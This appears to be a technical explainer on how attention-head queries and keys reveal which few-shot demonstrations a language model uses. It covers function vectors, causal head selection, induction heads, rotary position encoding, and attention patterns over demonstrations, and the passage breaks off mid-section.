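# How queries and keys in attention heads show which examples a language model uses

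## Attention, queries and keys in a prompt with examples

In-context learning is a language model's ability to do a task defined by a few worked examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. A language model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of a word) from the tokens before it. If a prompt lists several English words with their French translations and then one more English word, a capable model continues with the French for that word, even if the prompt doesn't state the task.

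*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, gave few-shot prompting its usual definition. A few-shot prompt contains K pairs of a context and its completion, followed by one last context for the model to complete. Brown and colleagues typically set K between 10 and 100, as many pairs as would fit in GPT-3's window of 2,048 tokens. Fine-tuning, the older method, instead changes the model's weights using thousands of examples or more. Brown and colleagues deliberately left open whether a model learns a new task from the prompt or only recognizes a pattern it met in training.

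One way to find out which examples a language model uses is to trace how information gets from the examples to the prediction. In a transformer, the standard design for language models, only attention heads move information from one token to another. The feed-forward networks between attention layers process each token separately. So whatever a model takes from the examples has to pass through attention heads, and each head computes how much information to take from each token by comparing vectors called queries and keys.

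### One prompt and its parts

A small prompt is enough to show most of what matters:

> let: let, make: made, set: set, swim:

The prompt begins with three worked pairs, called demonstrations: "let: let", "make: made" and "set: set". The test input, "swim", comes next without an output, and the correct continuation is "swam". The final token is the colon after "swim", and the model predicts the next word from the vector it has built up at that position.

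Of the three demonstrations, only "make: made" distinguishes the past tense from copying. "Let: let" and "set: set" fit both, because these verbs have the same form in the present and the past. A model that used only those two could just as well answer "swim". All three together fit only the past tense, so the prompt has one right answer.

The prompt is modeled on those in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a Saarland University study of how individual demonstrations contribute to a model's internal representation of the task. The study's prompts use tabs instead of colons and line breaks instead of commas, so their final token is a tab.

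Papers in this literature use "query" for both the test input and a vector inside an attention head. Wang and colleagues call the test input the "ICL query" (ICL for in-context learning) and also write of the "Query" of the last token, which is the vector. *Contextualize-then-Aggregate* (Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues, 2025) also uses the word in both senses. The two are easy to confuse because the final token comes right after the test input, and "attention depends on the query" can mean either. Here "query" always means the vector.

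### What one head computes

At every layer a transformer keeps one vector per token, $x_i$ for the token at position $i$. A head multiplies that vector by three matrices, which training has set, and gets three shorter vectors:

$$q_i = W_Q x_i, \qquad k_i = W_K x_i, \qquad v_i = W_V x_i$$

These are the token's query, key and value. The query belongs to the position that is gathering information, and the key belongs to a position that may supply it. The value is the content that gets passed on. For a gathering position $i$ and a supplying position $j$, the head computes an attention logit, the dot product of query and key divided by the square root of the number $d$ of entries in each:

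$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}$$

The softmax function turns the logits into attention weights, positive numbers that add up to 1, and the head's output at position $i$ is the weighted sum of the values:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{l \le i} e^{s_{il}}}, \qquad o_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, v_j$$

The sums run only over positions up to $i$. A mask sets the logits of all later positions to minus infinity, so no token can receive information from later tokens.

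Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced this form of attention in *Attention Is All You Need* and explained why it divides dot products by $\sqrt{d}$. If the entries of a query and a key are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d$. With $d = 256$ entries per vector, typical dot products would be around 16 in size, and softmax would put nearly all the weight on one position, leaving almost no gradient for training. Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$ brings the typical size back to 1.

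In a toy head with invented numbers, each vector has four entries, so $\sqrt{d} = 2$. We consider only three of the keys available to the final colon, those of the output words "made", "set" and "let". The query is (2, 2, 0, 0), and the keys are (1, 1, 0, 0) for "made", (1, 0, 1, 0) for "set" and (0, 0, 1, 1) for "let". The dot products are 4, 2 and 0, and dividing them by $\sqrt{d}$ gives logits of 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11. Dividing each by the sum gives weights of about 0.67 for "made", 0.24 for "set" and 0.09 for "let". The head's output is 0.67 times the value of "made" plus 0.24 times the value of "set" plus 0.09 times the value of "let".

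Softmax weights depend only on the differences between logits. Logits of 7, 6 and 5 would give exactly the same weights as 2, 1 and 0, and a logit that is larger by 1 always gets $e$ (about 2.7) times the weight. The weight on one token therefore also depends on the keys of the others. If the key of "set" came to match the query as well as the key of "made" does, the weight on "made" would fall from 0.67 to 0.47, even with the query and the key of "made" unchanged. For this reason, "query-key alignment" in this report means how large a dot product is relative to those of the other keys in the same prompt.

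Substituting the definitions of $q$ and $k$ into the logit gives $x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x_j / \sqrt{d}$. This is linear in $x_i$ for a fixed $x_j$, and linear in $x_j$ for a fixed $x_i$. Researchers at Anthropic use this property in a method published in the Transformer Circuits Thread. If one can write both token vectors as sums of interpretable parts, the logit is a sum of contributions, one for each pair of a query part and a key part. The softmax applied afterward does not split this way.

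Real models alter the formula somewhat. Google DeepMind's technical report *Gemma 2* (2024) describes the family that includes gemma-2-2b, the main model of Wang and colleagues. Its attention layers replace each logit $s$ with $50 \tanh(s/50)$, which keeps it between −50 and 50. A logit of 2 barely changes, but logits of 100 and 50 become about 48 and 38, so a lead of 50 shrinks to 10. The cap preserves the ranking of the keys but can change their attention weights. *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes how the successor family replaced the cap with normalization of the queries and keys, which limits how much their lengths can increase the size of a logit. Anyone who recomputes attention weights from recorded queries and keys must use the model's version of the formula.

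### Many heads, and keys that carry context

Each layer runs several heads, each with its own query matrix, and combines their outputs. Vaswani and colleagues used eight per layer because several heads can attend to different things at once, whereas a single head would have to average over them. Gemma-2-2b also has eight heads per layer and 26 layers, which makes 208 heads, each with vectors of 256 entries. The model saves memory by having only four sets of keys and values per layer, so two heads share each set. Heads that share keys can still attend to different tokens because their queries differ. Most of the 208 heads may have little to do with the task in the prompt. Wang and colleagues concentrate on 20 that they select by a causal test. They call the sum of these heads' outputs at the final token a function vector.

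A match between a query and a key is harder to interpret in deeper layers. In the first layer, the vector of "made" comes from that word alone. In every later layer, the head computes queries, keys and values from the output of the layer below, where attention has already added information from earlier tokens. A key at "made" in a middle layer can therefore hold information about "make", about the pairing of the two words, and about "let: let" before them. It cannot hold information about "set: set" or "swim", because the mask blocks all later text. For the same reason, the first demonstration's keys cannot reflect how it compares with the other demonstrations, although the last demonstration's keys can reflect all of them.

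*On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) measured this kind of mixing by tracing, layer by layer, how much of each input token remained in the vector at its own position. It found strong mixing from the third layer on, and concluded that an attention weight cannot safely be read as the degree to which one word attends to another. It also found that the original token could usually be recovered from the vector, even where other tokens had contributed more to it. So when a query strongly matches the key at "made", that key comes from a vector that probably still identifies the word but also contains an unknown amount of information from earlier tokens.

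### How position enters the match

The equations so far do not depend on word order. Two copies of a token with identical vectors would get the same attention logits, however far apart they were. Models therefore need another way to encode position, and according to *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) the predominant one is now rotary position encoding. Su, Lu and colleagues (2021) proposed it in *RoFormer*, and both the Gemma and the Llama 3 models use it.

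The method splits each query and key into pairs of entries and treats every pair as a point in a plane. Before taking the dot product, the head rotates each point by an angle proportional to the token's position. For one such pair, with a query at position $m$, a key at position $n$ and a rotation of $\theta$ per token, write $R(\phi)$ for rotation by the angle $\phi$. Then

$$\bigl(R(m\theta)\,q\bigr)^\top \bigl(R(n\theta)\,k\bigr) = q^\top R(-m\theta)\,R(n\theta)\,k = q^\top R\bigl((n-m)\theta\bigr)\,k$$

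The two rotations partly cancel, leaving only the distance $n-m$ between the two tokens. *Position Encoding in Transformers* (2026), a survey of such methods, states that each rotated vector depends on its absolute position, while the dot product depends on position only through this distance.

Each pair of entries rotates at its own speed. With the standard setting, the fastest rotates by 1 radian per token and the slowest by roughly one ten-thousandth of a radian. If each word and punctuation mark in the example prompt counts as one token, the final colon is 3 tokens after the output "set", 7 after "made" and 11 after the output "let". Suppose the query and all three keys have the same vector of length 1 in some pair of entries. Without rotation, that pair would add 1 to each key's dot product with the query. With rotation, the fastest pair adds −0.99 for "set", 0.75 for "made" and almost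 exactly 0 for "let", while the slowest pair still adds 1 to within a millionth for all three. Fast pairs are therefore suited to picking out exact positions, and slow pairs to matching content at any distance found in a short prompt.

Su and colleagues listed as a merit of rotary positional encodings that dependence between tokens decays with distance, which would bias attention toward recent demonstrations if it held generally. Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024) showed in *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* that it does not. The decay appears when the query and key are constant, already aligned vectors, but when they are drawn at random from a normal distribution, their expected dot product is 0 at every distance. Barbero and colleagues also proved that for any query and any chosen distance, there is a key whose attention weight peaks exactly at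 that distance.

In Gemma 7B, an earlier relative of gemma-2-2b, they found that queries and keys have by far their largest entries in the slow pairs, which they suspect carry meaning. A few heads, mainly in the first and last layers, use the fast pairs to attend purely by position, for instance always to the previous token. Results for Llama 3.1 8B were consistent. So if a head favors late demonstrations, this is a result of its training, since rotation does not force every head to favor them.

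Comparisons of queries and keys across prompts depend on whether the vectors were recorded before or after the rotation. Vectors recorded after it give the model's actual logits, but the same word then has different keys at different positions. Recording them before the rotation avoids this, but their dot products are no longer the ones the model used.

### Two runs of the same model

Keys in the middle layers carry context, so it would help to see what they look like without it. Bakalova and colleagues described in-context learning in Gemma 2 as a two-step process in which demonstrations take in information from earlier demonstrations (contextualization), and heads at the final token then collect the results (aggregation). To isolate contextualization, Wang and colleagues run the model twice. In the contextualized run, they leave the model intact. In the uncontextualized run, they set to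 zero every attention weight between different components of the prompt, where each demonstration is one component and the test input is another. They keep the attention weights within each component and from all components to the final token.

For the example prompt, the earlier tokens available to each position are these:

| Position | Contextualized run | Uncontextualized run |
|---|---|---|
| output "let" | "let:" | "let:" |
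| output "made" | "let: let, make:" | "make:" |
| output "set" | "let: let, make: made, set:" | "set:" |
| test input "swim" | all three demonstrations | none |
| final colon | the whole prompt | the whole prompt |

In the uncontextualized run, the key at "made" can still encode that "make" became "made", but not that the previous demonstration only repeated a word. The vector at "swim" contains no information about the verbs listed before it. But the final colon can attend to all the demonstrations in both runs, from the first layer up, so its query in a middle layer can depend on them even when they cannot depend on each other. Positions are also unchanged, so "set: set" is still the nearest demonstration and any preference for recent text can operate as before.

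Wang and colleagues attribute differences between the runs to contextualization, which is where the runs differ by construction. But their cut sets weights to zero, which removes both what the words contribute through the cut links and the evidence that the prompt is a list of pairs in a fixed format. It also puts the model in a state that never occurred in training. A worse result in the uncontextualized run could come from any of these changes, and comparing the two runs does not separate them. Bakalova and colleagues removed the words' contribution but preserved the evidence of the format. They left the links in place and replaced the keys and values passing through them with ones recorded on a prompt of random words with the same separators.

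### The ten tasks

The experiments of Wang and colleagues use ten tasks, all of them short mappings from one item to another. In five of them every demonstration points to the same rule:

- country to capital ("China: Beijing")
- person to sport ("Lionel Messi: soccer")
- park to country ("Talampaya National Park: Argentina")
- present to past tense ("swim: swam")
- English to French ("west: ouest")

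The other five mix ambiguous demonstrations with unambiguous ones:

| Task | Ambiguous | Unambiguous | Competing task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present to past tense | let: let | make: made | copying |
| Simplified to traditional Chinese | 堂: 堂 | 卫: 衛 | copying |
| English to Japanese | university: 大学 | onion: 玉ねぎ | English to Chinese |
| English to French | menu: menu | soldier: soldat | copying |
| Lower case to capitalized | Jupiter: Jupiter | indigo: Indigo | copying |

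Ambiguity arises in different ways. Many Chinese characters are the same in both scripts, and English shares words such as "menu" with French. "大学" is the word for "university" in both Chinese and Japanese. "Jupiter" is already capitalized, so writing it correctly doesn't change it.

In four of the five tasks, an ambiguous demonstration is also one whose output repeats its input. On those four, a head that gave less weight to repeated words would behave just like a head that gave more weight to informative demonstrations. Only the Japanese task can distinguish the two, because "university" and "大学" share no characters, so its results deserve more attention than those of any other single task. Even there, a surface cue may help the head, because in the pair that Wang and colleagues print, the unambiguous output contains Japanese syllabic script and the ambiguous one does not.

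Prompts contain three, five or ten demonstrations. For the ambiguous tasks, Wang and colleagues set the ratio of ambiguous to unambiguous demonstrations at 2 to 1, so that there is conflict but also enough information to resolve it. The ratio is exact only with three demonstrations, as in the example prompt. The plotted prompts with five demonstrations have two unambiguous ones, and those with ten have three. Each ambiguous task has two arrangements, with the unambiguous demonstrations in different positions, so that a preference for certain positions is not mistaken for a preference for informative content.

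They ran these prompts through six open models: Gemma 2 with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, Llama 3.2 with 1 and 3 billion, and an instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. All are small compared with the leading models of 2026. Such work needs access to all of a model's queries, keys and values, which the makers of closed models do not give to outsiders.

### What a match could mean

Suppose that in one head of gemma-2-2b, the query at the final colon has a larger dot product with the key at "made" than with any other key in the prompt. It follows only that "made" gets the largest attention weight in that head, and that its value vector enters the head's output with that weight.

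A match between the final token's query and the keys of a demonstration such as "make: made" does not by itself show what caused the match or whether it affected the answer. The match might come from the demonstration's content or from its position. The key might attract attention whatever the query, or the other demonstrations might have shaped the query so that it fits this key. The value that the head passes on may also be tiny, or later layers may not use it, in which case the model would have answered "swam" without it.

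## How the heads that matter are found

Each of the 208 attention heads in gemma-2-2b spreads a total attention weight of 1 over the prompt, so researchers can rank heads by attention weight only after choosing which tokens to count. If they ranked heads by their weight on unambiguous demonstrations such as "make: made", they could not then present the top heads' preference for such demonstrations as a discovery, because they would have selected the heads for that preference.

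A large attention weight may also have no effect on the answer. Models often put excess attention on a few uninformative tokens, usually the first one in the prompt. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (Adler, Byers and Crovella, 2026) describes this as "do-nothing" routing. The "top" heads therefore have to be those for which intervening on the head's output changes the model's answer.

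### The average indirect effect

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, introduced the standard way to find such heads, and Wang and colleagues follow it closely. For one head and the past-tense task, it works like this:

1. Run the model on many prompts with correct demonstrations, and average the head's output at the final token. Todd and colleagues used only prompts that the model answered correctly.
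2. Shuffle the outputs among the demonstrations, so that the example prompt becomes, for instance, "let: made, make: set, set: let, swim:". Run the model and record the probability of "swam".
3. Run the shuffled prompt again, but replace the head's output at the final token with the average from step 1.
4. Subtract the first probability of "swam" from the second.

If the probability rises from 0.10 to 0.16 (invented numbers), the head's causal indirect effect on this prompt is 0.06. Write $\bar a^{\,t}$ for the head's average output on good prompts for task $t$, $\tilde p$ for a shuffled prompt, and $f(\tilde p)[y]$ for the probability that the model gives the right answer $y$. Then

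$$\mathrm{CIE}(a \mid \tilde p) = f(\tilde p \mid a := \bar a^{\,t})[y] - f(\tilde p)[y]$$

The average indirect effect is the mean of this quantity over the $N_t$ shuffled prompts for each task $t$, and then over all $M$ tasks. With $\tilde p_{t,i}$ for the $i$-th shuffled prompt of task $t$,

$$\mathrm{AIE}(a) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{t=1}^{M}\left(\frac{1}{N_t}\sum_{i=1}^{N_t}\mathrm{CIE}(a \mid \tilde p_{t,i})\right)$$

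Todd and colleagues rank heads by this number. Wang and colleagues average it within each task and keep the heads that score consistently high across tasks.

The average in step 1 comes from prompts with many different test inputs, so it cannot single out "swam". It can only raise that word's probability by supplying information about the task, which the rest of the model then applies to "swim". The shuffled prompt also contains some of this information, since it still lists past-tense verbs. Across six tasks, GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, got 39.1% of answers right on shuffled prompts, compared with 5.5% when given only the test input. A head that only indicates what kind of word should come next may score low because the shuffled prompt already provides that information.

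Most heads have almost no effect. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, computed the scores for four Llama and Qwen models and found that most were clustered at zero, with a few larger ones. In GPT-J, Todd and colleagues kept the top 10 of 448 heads. These are mostly in the early-middle layers, and at the final token they attend mainly to the outputs of the demonstrations. They were not selected for this attention pattern, so it is a finding about where they get their information.

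### Function vectors and the injection test

Before a head's output reaches the token's own vector, the model multiplies it by one more matrix, which gives it the same length as that vector. One can therefore add up the outputs of different heads. Todd and colleagues define the function vector of a task as the sum of the average outputs of the selected heads $\mathcal A$. Wang and colleagues need to know what a single prompt contributes, so they sum the outputs on that prompt $p$ alone:

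$$v_t = \sum_{a \in \mathcal A} \bar a^{\,t} \qquad\text{and}\qquad v(p) = \sum_{a \in \mathcal A} a(p)$$

To test a function vector, researchers give the model a prompt without demonstrations, such as "swim:", and add the vector at the final token in some layer $\ell$, multiplied by a scale $\alpha$:

$$h^{(\ell)} \leftarrow h^{(\ell)} + \alpha\, v$$

The test succeeds if "swam" becomes the most probable next word, and injection accuracy is the share of test inputs for which it succeeds. When Todd and colleagues added function vectors about a third of the way through the layers, accuracy on prompts without demonstrations rose from 5.5% to 57.5% for GPT-J and from 8.2% to 83.8% for Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters. Adding the average of GPT-J's whole final-token vector, instead of the sum over ten heads, gave only 9.5%. The vectors also worked in ordinary text. GPT-J completed 'The word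 "x", means' with an antonym in 55.2% of cases with the antonym vector, up from 1.5% without it. The effect dropped sharply when the vectors were added in late layers, which suggests that a function vector works by triggering computation in the layers that follow.

Wang and colleagues do not fix the layer or the scale. They try every combination in a range set for each model and report the highest accuracy:

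$$\mathrm{Acc}_{\max}(v) = \max_{\ell,\,\alpha}\ \mathrm{Acc}^{(\ell,\alpha)}(v)$$

| Model | Heads kept | All heads | Share | Scales | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2b | 20 | 208 | 9.6% | 1 to 25 | 0 to 9 |
| Gemma-2-9b | 20 | 672 | 3.0% | 1 to 30 | 0 to 13 |
| Gemma-2-27b | 70 | 1,472 | 4.8% | 1 to 30 | 0 to 15 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 20 | 512 | 3.9% | 1 to 4 | 0 to 5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 50 | 672 | 7.4% | 0.5 to 4 | 0 to 19 |
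| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 50 | 1,024 | 4.9% | 1 to 24 | 0 to 22 |

How many heads to keep is a judgment call. Wang and colleagues describe it as an empirical value that tends to grow with model size, but they kept different numbers for Gemma-2-9b and Llama-3.2-3B, 20 for one and 50 for the other, even though both models have the same total number of heads.

The maximum injection accuracy over a sweep of scales is a best case. This matters little when comparing two vectors from the same model with the same sweep, as Wang and colleagues mostly do. But a scale of 25 makes the vector 25 times as large as the one the heads produced. High injection accuracy is therefore good evidence that a vector can start the task, but weaker evidence of how much it contributes in a normal prompt.

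### Induction heads, the earlier candidate

Before function vectors, the main explanation of in-context learning was the induction head, which Elhage and colleagues identified in 2021 and Olsson and colleagues studied further in 2022. An induction head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, and makes the model more likely to output that token next. If a text contains "Ana Ruiz" and later "Ana" again, the head attends to "Ruiz". Olsson and colleagues found that in small models these heads emerged in training just as in-context learning improved, and that removing them made in-context learning worse.

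In a few-shot prompt, an induction head at the final colon would attend to the outputs that followed the earlier colons: "let", "made" and "set". The ten heads in GPT-J attend in much the same way, so their attention on such a prompt cannot show whether they are induction heads. When Todd and colleagues tested these heads on other texts with repeated tokens, only some of them showed the induction pattern.

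Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. For each head's induction score, they repeated a sequence of 50 random tokens and measured the attention weight from each token in the second copy to the token after its first occurrence. The function-vector score was the average indirect effect. They classed the top 2% of heads on each score as that kind. The two sets had no heads in common in seven models and overlapped by 5 to 15% in the rest, but the scores were correlated. In most models, function-vector heads were at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction score, and induction heads were at around the same percentiles for function-vector score.

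This correlation complicates any test that removes heads. In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, Crosbie and Shutova removed a small number of induction heads from Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. Performance on abstract pattern tasks fell by up to about 32%, and on language tasks the models lost most of the benefit of demonstrations. Yin and Steinhardt also found that removing induction heads hurt few-shot accuracy. But when they kept the induction heads that were also among the top function-vector heads, removing the rest did about as much damage as removing random heads in models above 1 billion parameters. Removing function-vector heads while keeping the top induction heads still reduced accuracy substantially. The two kinds of head mattered about equally in the smallest model, and the gap between them widened with model size.

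Few-shot accuracy is close to what the function-vector score measures, so the comparison somewhat favors function-vector heads. Yin and Steinhardt reduced this problem by selecting heads on 26 tasks and testing on 19 others. They also used a measure from Olsson and colleagues, how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In models above 345 million parameters, removing induction heads hurt this measure more than removing function-vector heads did. Much of the disagreement therefore comes from using "in-context learning" to mean two different things. For prompts like "let: let, make: made, set: set, swim:", the relevant one is few-shot accuracy.

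The two kinds of head are also linked through training. In seven models from the Pythia family, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many function-vector heads had high induction scores early in training that later fell, and Yin and Steinhardt found no head that changed from a function-vector head into an induction head. They conjecture that learning induction first helps heads learn the more complex function-vector mechanism, although some function-vector heads never had a high induction score. Their alternative conjecture is that a function-vector head combines induction with something else, but this fits poorly with the finding that removing function-vector heads with low induction scores still harms performance.

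### Recognizing the task and learning the mapping

A high average indirect effect doesn't show whether a head contributes the set of possible answers or the rule for choosing among them. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (Yang, Cho and Inoue, 2025) separates these two roles, mainly on classification tasks, and calls the first task recognition and the second task learning. In a sentiment task, task recognition means identifying "positive" and "negative" as the possible answers, and task learning means working out which one fits the test input.

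They score heads by the direction of their outputs. A model rates each possible next token by the dot product of its final vector with a vector $u$ belonging to that token, called its unembedding. The unembeddings of the labels span a small subspace. A head's recognition score is the length of its output $a$ after projection onto that subspace. Its learning score measures how far the output favors the correct label $y^*$ over the other labels $y'$, relative to that length:

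$$\mathrm{TR}(a) = \lVert \mathrm{Proj}\, a \rVert, \qquad \mathrm{TL}(a) = \frac{\mathrm{mean}_{y' \neq y^*}\; a \cdot (u_{y^*} - u_{y'})}{\lVert \mathrm{Proj}\, a \rVert}$$

Yang and colleagues removed the top 3% of heads on each score from Llama3-8B and averaged the results over seven datasets, with eight demonstrations per prompt. Without the recognition heads, the share of answers that were labels, whether right or wrong, fell from nearly 100% to about 20%. Without the learning heads, that share fell by only about 10%, but accuracy fell by about 30%, because the model usually still answered with a label but more often chose the wrong one.

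When Yang and colleagues scrambled the letters of the demonstration texts, which left no mapping to learn, removing the learning heads had little effect. Removing the recognition heads also had little effect when the labels were replaced with arbitrary tokens such as "0" and "1". This second result supports the separation between the two kinds of heads, but the recognition heads seem to be tied to the labels on which they were found, because heads that recognized any set of labels in a prompt should have mattered for "0" and "1" too.

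The recognition heads attend more to the demonstrations' labels, while the learning heads attend mostly to the test input. Induction heads overlap much more with the recognition heads than with the learning heads. The top 10% of induction heads rank on average around the top 20% for recognition, but only around the top 50% for learning. Injecting the outputs of recognition heads as vectors restored few-shot accuracy on classification, while injecting those of learning heads worked better for writing short reviews with a given sentiment. It is unclear how this division applies to a task like naming a country's capital, where the demonstrations don't repeat labels from a short list.

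### Other criteria, other heads

In 2026, Opiełka and colleagues found support for causal selection as a way to find heads that drive the answer, but disputed what those heads represent. They ranked heads by average indirect effect and, separately, by how similar a head's outputs are for prompts that share a concept, such as "antonym", but differ in format or language. The top 20 heads on the two rankings had one head in common in Llama 3.1 8B, none in Llama 3.1 70B, and four and one in two Qwen models. Function vectors for the same concept were nearly orthogonal between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts, so they encode the format as well as the task. But causal selection across formats still found the same function-vector heads. The heads ranked highly by similarity could barely start a task in a prompt without demonstrations, although they could strengthen one of two tasks already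 in a prompt.

Adler and colleagues select heads without shuffled prompts. They predict each head's output from its average attention behavior over a large body of text, then choose the heads that deviate most from the prediction on a given task. The resulting vectors transferred the task about as well as those from causal selection, with far less computation. *Quantifying Aleatoric Uncertainty of In-Context Learning* (2026) reports task-specific causal heads at every number of demonstrations from 4 to 10, which is modest evidence that head selection doesn't depend on one prompt length.

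Ranking heads by their positive effect leaves out those that work against the right answer. In *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, Han-yu Wang (2026) looked for both kinds in three Pythia models, using two tasks in which the model must infer a rule and answer A or B. Across the six combinations of model and task, 54 selected heads supported the right answer and 27 suppressed it (heads selected in both tasks are counted twice). Removing the suppressing heads raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points. The models' original accuracy was barely above chance, at 55 to 61%, so these heads may matter less in models that do the task well. Han-yu Wang also used a different initial screen from the standard method and left open how much the heads selected by the two methods overlap.

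In Pythia-410M, one group of heads suppressed the right answer on a rule task but supported it on antonyms, so averaging over tasks can hide such heads entirely. In the same model, removing the supporting heads shifted the preference for the right answer about as much as removing the suppressing heads did, but in the opposite direction. Removing both groups left the preference almost unchanged.

Results about queries and keys apply only to the heads selected for study, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. If their averages for gemma-2-2b show attention shifting toward "make: made", the shift is in 20 of the model's 208 heads. A study of other heads, such as the "in-context heads" of Yu and Ananiadou, could find a different pattern without contradicting them. The selected heads also account for only part of the prediction. Todd and colleagues tested their function vectors only on inputs that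 the model answered correctly with ten demonstrations, and in GPT-J the function vector alone failed on 42.5% of those inputs.

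## Which demonstrations the heads attend to

The most direct way to see which demonstrations a head attends to is to add up the final token's attention weights for each demonstration and average the sums over many prompts. Researchers have done this for prompts where the model must match the test input to similar demonstrations, and for prompts like "let: let, make: made, set: set, swim:", where it must work out which rule the demonstrations share.

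### Matching sentences to "foo" and "bar"

Yu and Ananiadou (2024), in *How do Large Language Models Learn In-Context?*, studied the first kind. They had models classify sentences, but replaced meaningful labels such as "positive" with "foo" and "bar". The meaning of the label words was then no help, and the model had to use the pairing of sentences and labels in the prompt. Each prompt had four labeled sentences and a fifth to label:

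> S0: bar S1: bar S2: foo S3: foo S4:

S2, S3 and S4 belong to the same class, so the right answer is "foo". A second version of each prompt swapped the two labels, making "bar" the right answer. The sentences came from five datasets, including news topics, product reviews and hate speech. The models were Llama-7B and GPT-J.

Yu and Ananiadou looked for the heads that mattered by setting each head's parameters to zero and measuring the loss of accuracy. They also measured how much each head's output directly raised the probability of the predicted label. In each model, 12 heads (about 1% of the heads in Llama-7B) ranked high on both measures, six favoring "foo" and six favoring "bar".

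Their best-known result is that intervening on these heads cut accuracy from 87.6% to 24.4%. Both figures are averages over the two models and the two labels, and the second comes from removing only the six heads that favor the right answer. The full results, in percent, are more informative:

| Model and right answer | Intact | Without "foo" heads | Without "bar" heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B, "foo" | 86.0 | 0.01 | 99.3 |
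| Llama-7B, "bar" | 89.0 | 99.2 | 35.4 |
| GPT-J, "foo" | 81.4 | 10.6 | 98.9 |
| GPT-J, "bar" | 94.1 | 99.9 | 51.4 |

Guessing between two labels would give 50%, so 24.4% is worse than guessing. Without its "foo" heads, Llama-7B almost never got "foo" right and almost always got "bar" right. The intervention biased the model toward "bar", which is different from making it unable to compare sentences.

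Yu and Ananiadou found that when "foo" was the right answer, the "foo" heads in Llama-7B put 0.74 of their attention on the two "foo" tokens and 0.05 on the two "bar" tokens. Swapping the labels lowered the "foo" heads' attention to "foo" by 22% and raised the "bar" heads' attention to "bar" by 91%. In GPT-J, the changes were −43% and +86%. The label information in the values at those tokens also changed, but in no consistent direction, so Yu and Ananiadou concluded that the change in attention was the main reason the answer switched.

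One hypothesis is that the query and key matrices act as "two towers", which separately learn to map their inputs into a shared space where the dot product measures similarity. The key at a label token would represent the sentence before it, and the query at the final token would represent mainly the test sentence. The more similar the two are, the more of that label the head would pass on. An example from GPT-2 large fits this hypothesis well. In the prompt "love: bar like: bar eight: foo two: foo one:", the vocabulary words closest to one head's key at the last "foo" included "three", "twelve" and "sixteen", so the key held information about the number before "foo".

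A weakness of this design is that, in both versions of the prompt, the two demonstrations that match the test sentence are also the two nearest to it. Exchanging the labels moves "bar" from the far pair to the near pair, so a head that attended more to recent text would show the same shift. Yu and Ananiadou's test of order suggests that position matters. When they moved the two "foo" demonstrations to the front, "foo" was still the right answer, but attention to "foo" fell and attention to "bar" rose. Removing the effect of position inside the 12 heads reduced the variation in attention across four orders by about 40%, but the variation in accuracy fell by only 23% in Llama-7B and 11% in GPT-J. They attributed the remaining variation to position effects in earlier layers.

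Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, held position fixed by replacing the sentence in one demonstration with a sentence of the other class and leaving the labels and their order unchanged. In Qwen3-4B, this moved the answer toward the other label, mostly through the keys at the label tokens. Substituting a different sentence of the same class had almost no effect. These results support the two-towers reading for classification with arbitrary labels. Recency may also matter, because the heads that did the matching favored late demonstrations as well. Their attention logits rose by 0.5 to 0.85 from the first label to the last, which multiplies the attention weight by about 1.6 to 2.3.

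### Clear tasks and recency

Wang and colleagues studied prompts in which the demonstrations share one rule. For each demonstration they summed the attention weights from the final token over all the demonstration's tokens, then averaged over the function-vector heads and 100 prompts. Call this average $m_i$ for demonstration $i$. Its share of all the attention on the $n$ demonstrations is

$$p_i = \frac{m_i}{\sum_{k=1}^{n} m_k}$$

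Wang and colleagues' ICML slides give $m_i$ for six models in the uncontextualized run, where demonstrations cannot take in information from each other. Each prompt had five demonstrations. In the Chinese task, the second and fourth are unambiguous, and an even split across all five would give those two a combined 40%.

| Model | Country to capital, 1st to 5th | Chinese, 1st to 5th | Share of 2nd and 4th in Chinese |
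|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2b | .12 .14 .14 .17 .22 | .12 .21 .13 .23 .15 | 52% |
| Gemma-2-9b | .11 .13 .13 .15 .16 | .14 .20 .15 .20 .17 | 47% |
| Gemma-2-27b | .12 .09 .10 .12 .15 | .13 .12 .10 .12 .09 | 43% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | .15 .17 .17 .20 .22 | .12 .22 .12 .23 .14 | 54% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | .09 .10 .11 .12 .12 | .10 .21 .10 .20 .09 | 59% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | .09 .10 .11 .13 .14 | .10 .17 .11 .20 .12 | 53% |

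When the demonstrations pair countries with their capitals, all of them are equally informative, but attention still mostly rises toward the end of the prompt (recency bias). In Gemma-2-2b the last demonstration gets 1.8 times the attention of the first, which is similar to what Gao and Gao found in other models. The bias is weaker in the other five models, and in Gemma-2-27b the first demonstration gets more attention than the second.

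Wang and colleagues summarize such profiles with two numbers. The center of attention mass is the average position of the attention, and normalized entropy measures how evenly it is spread:

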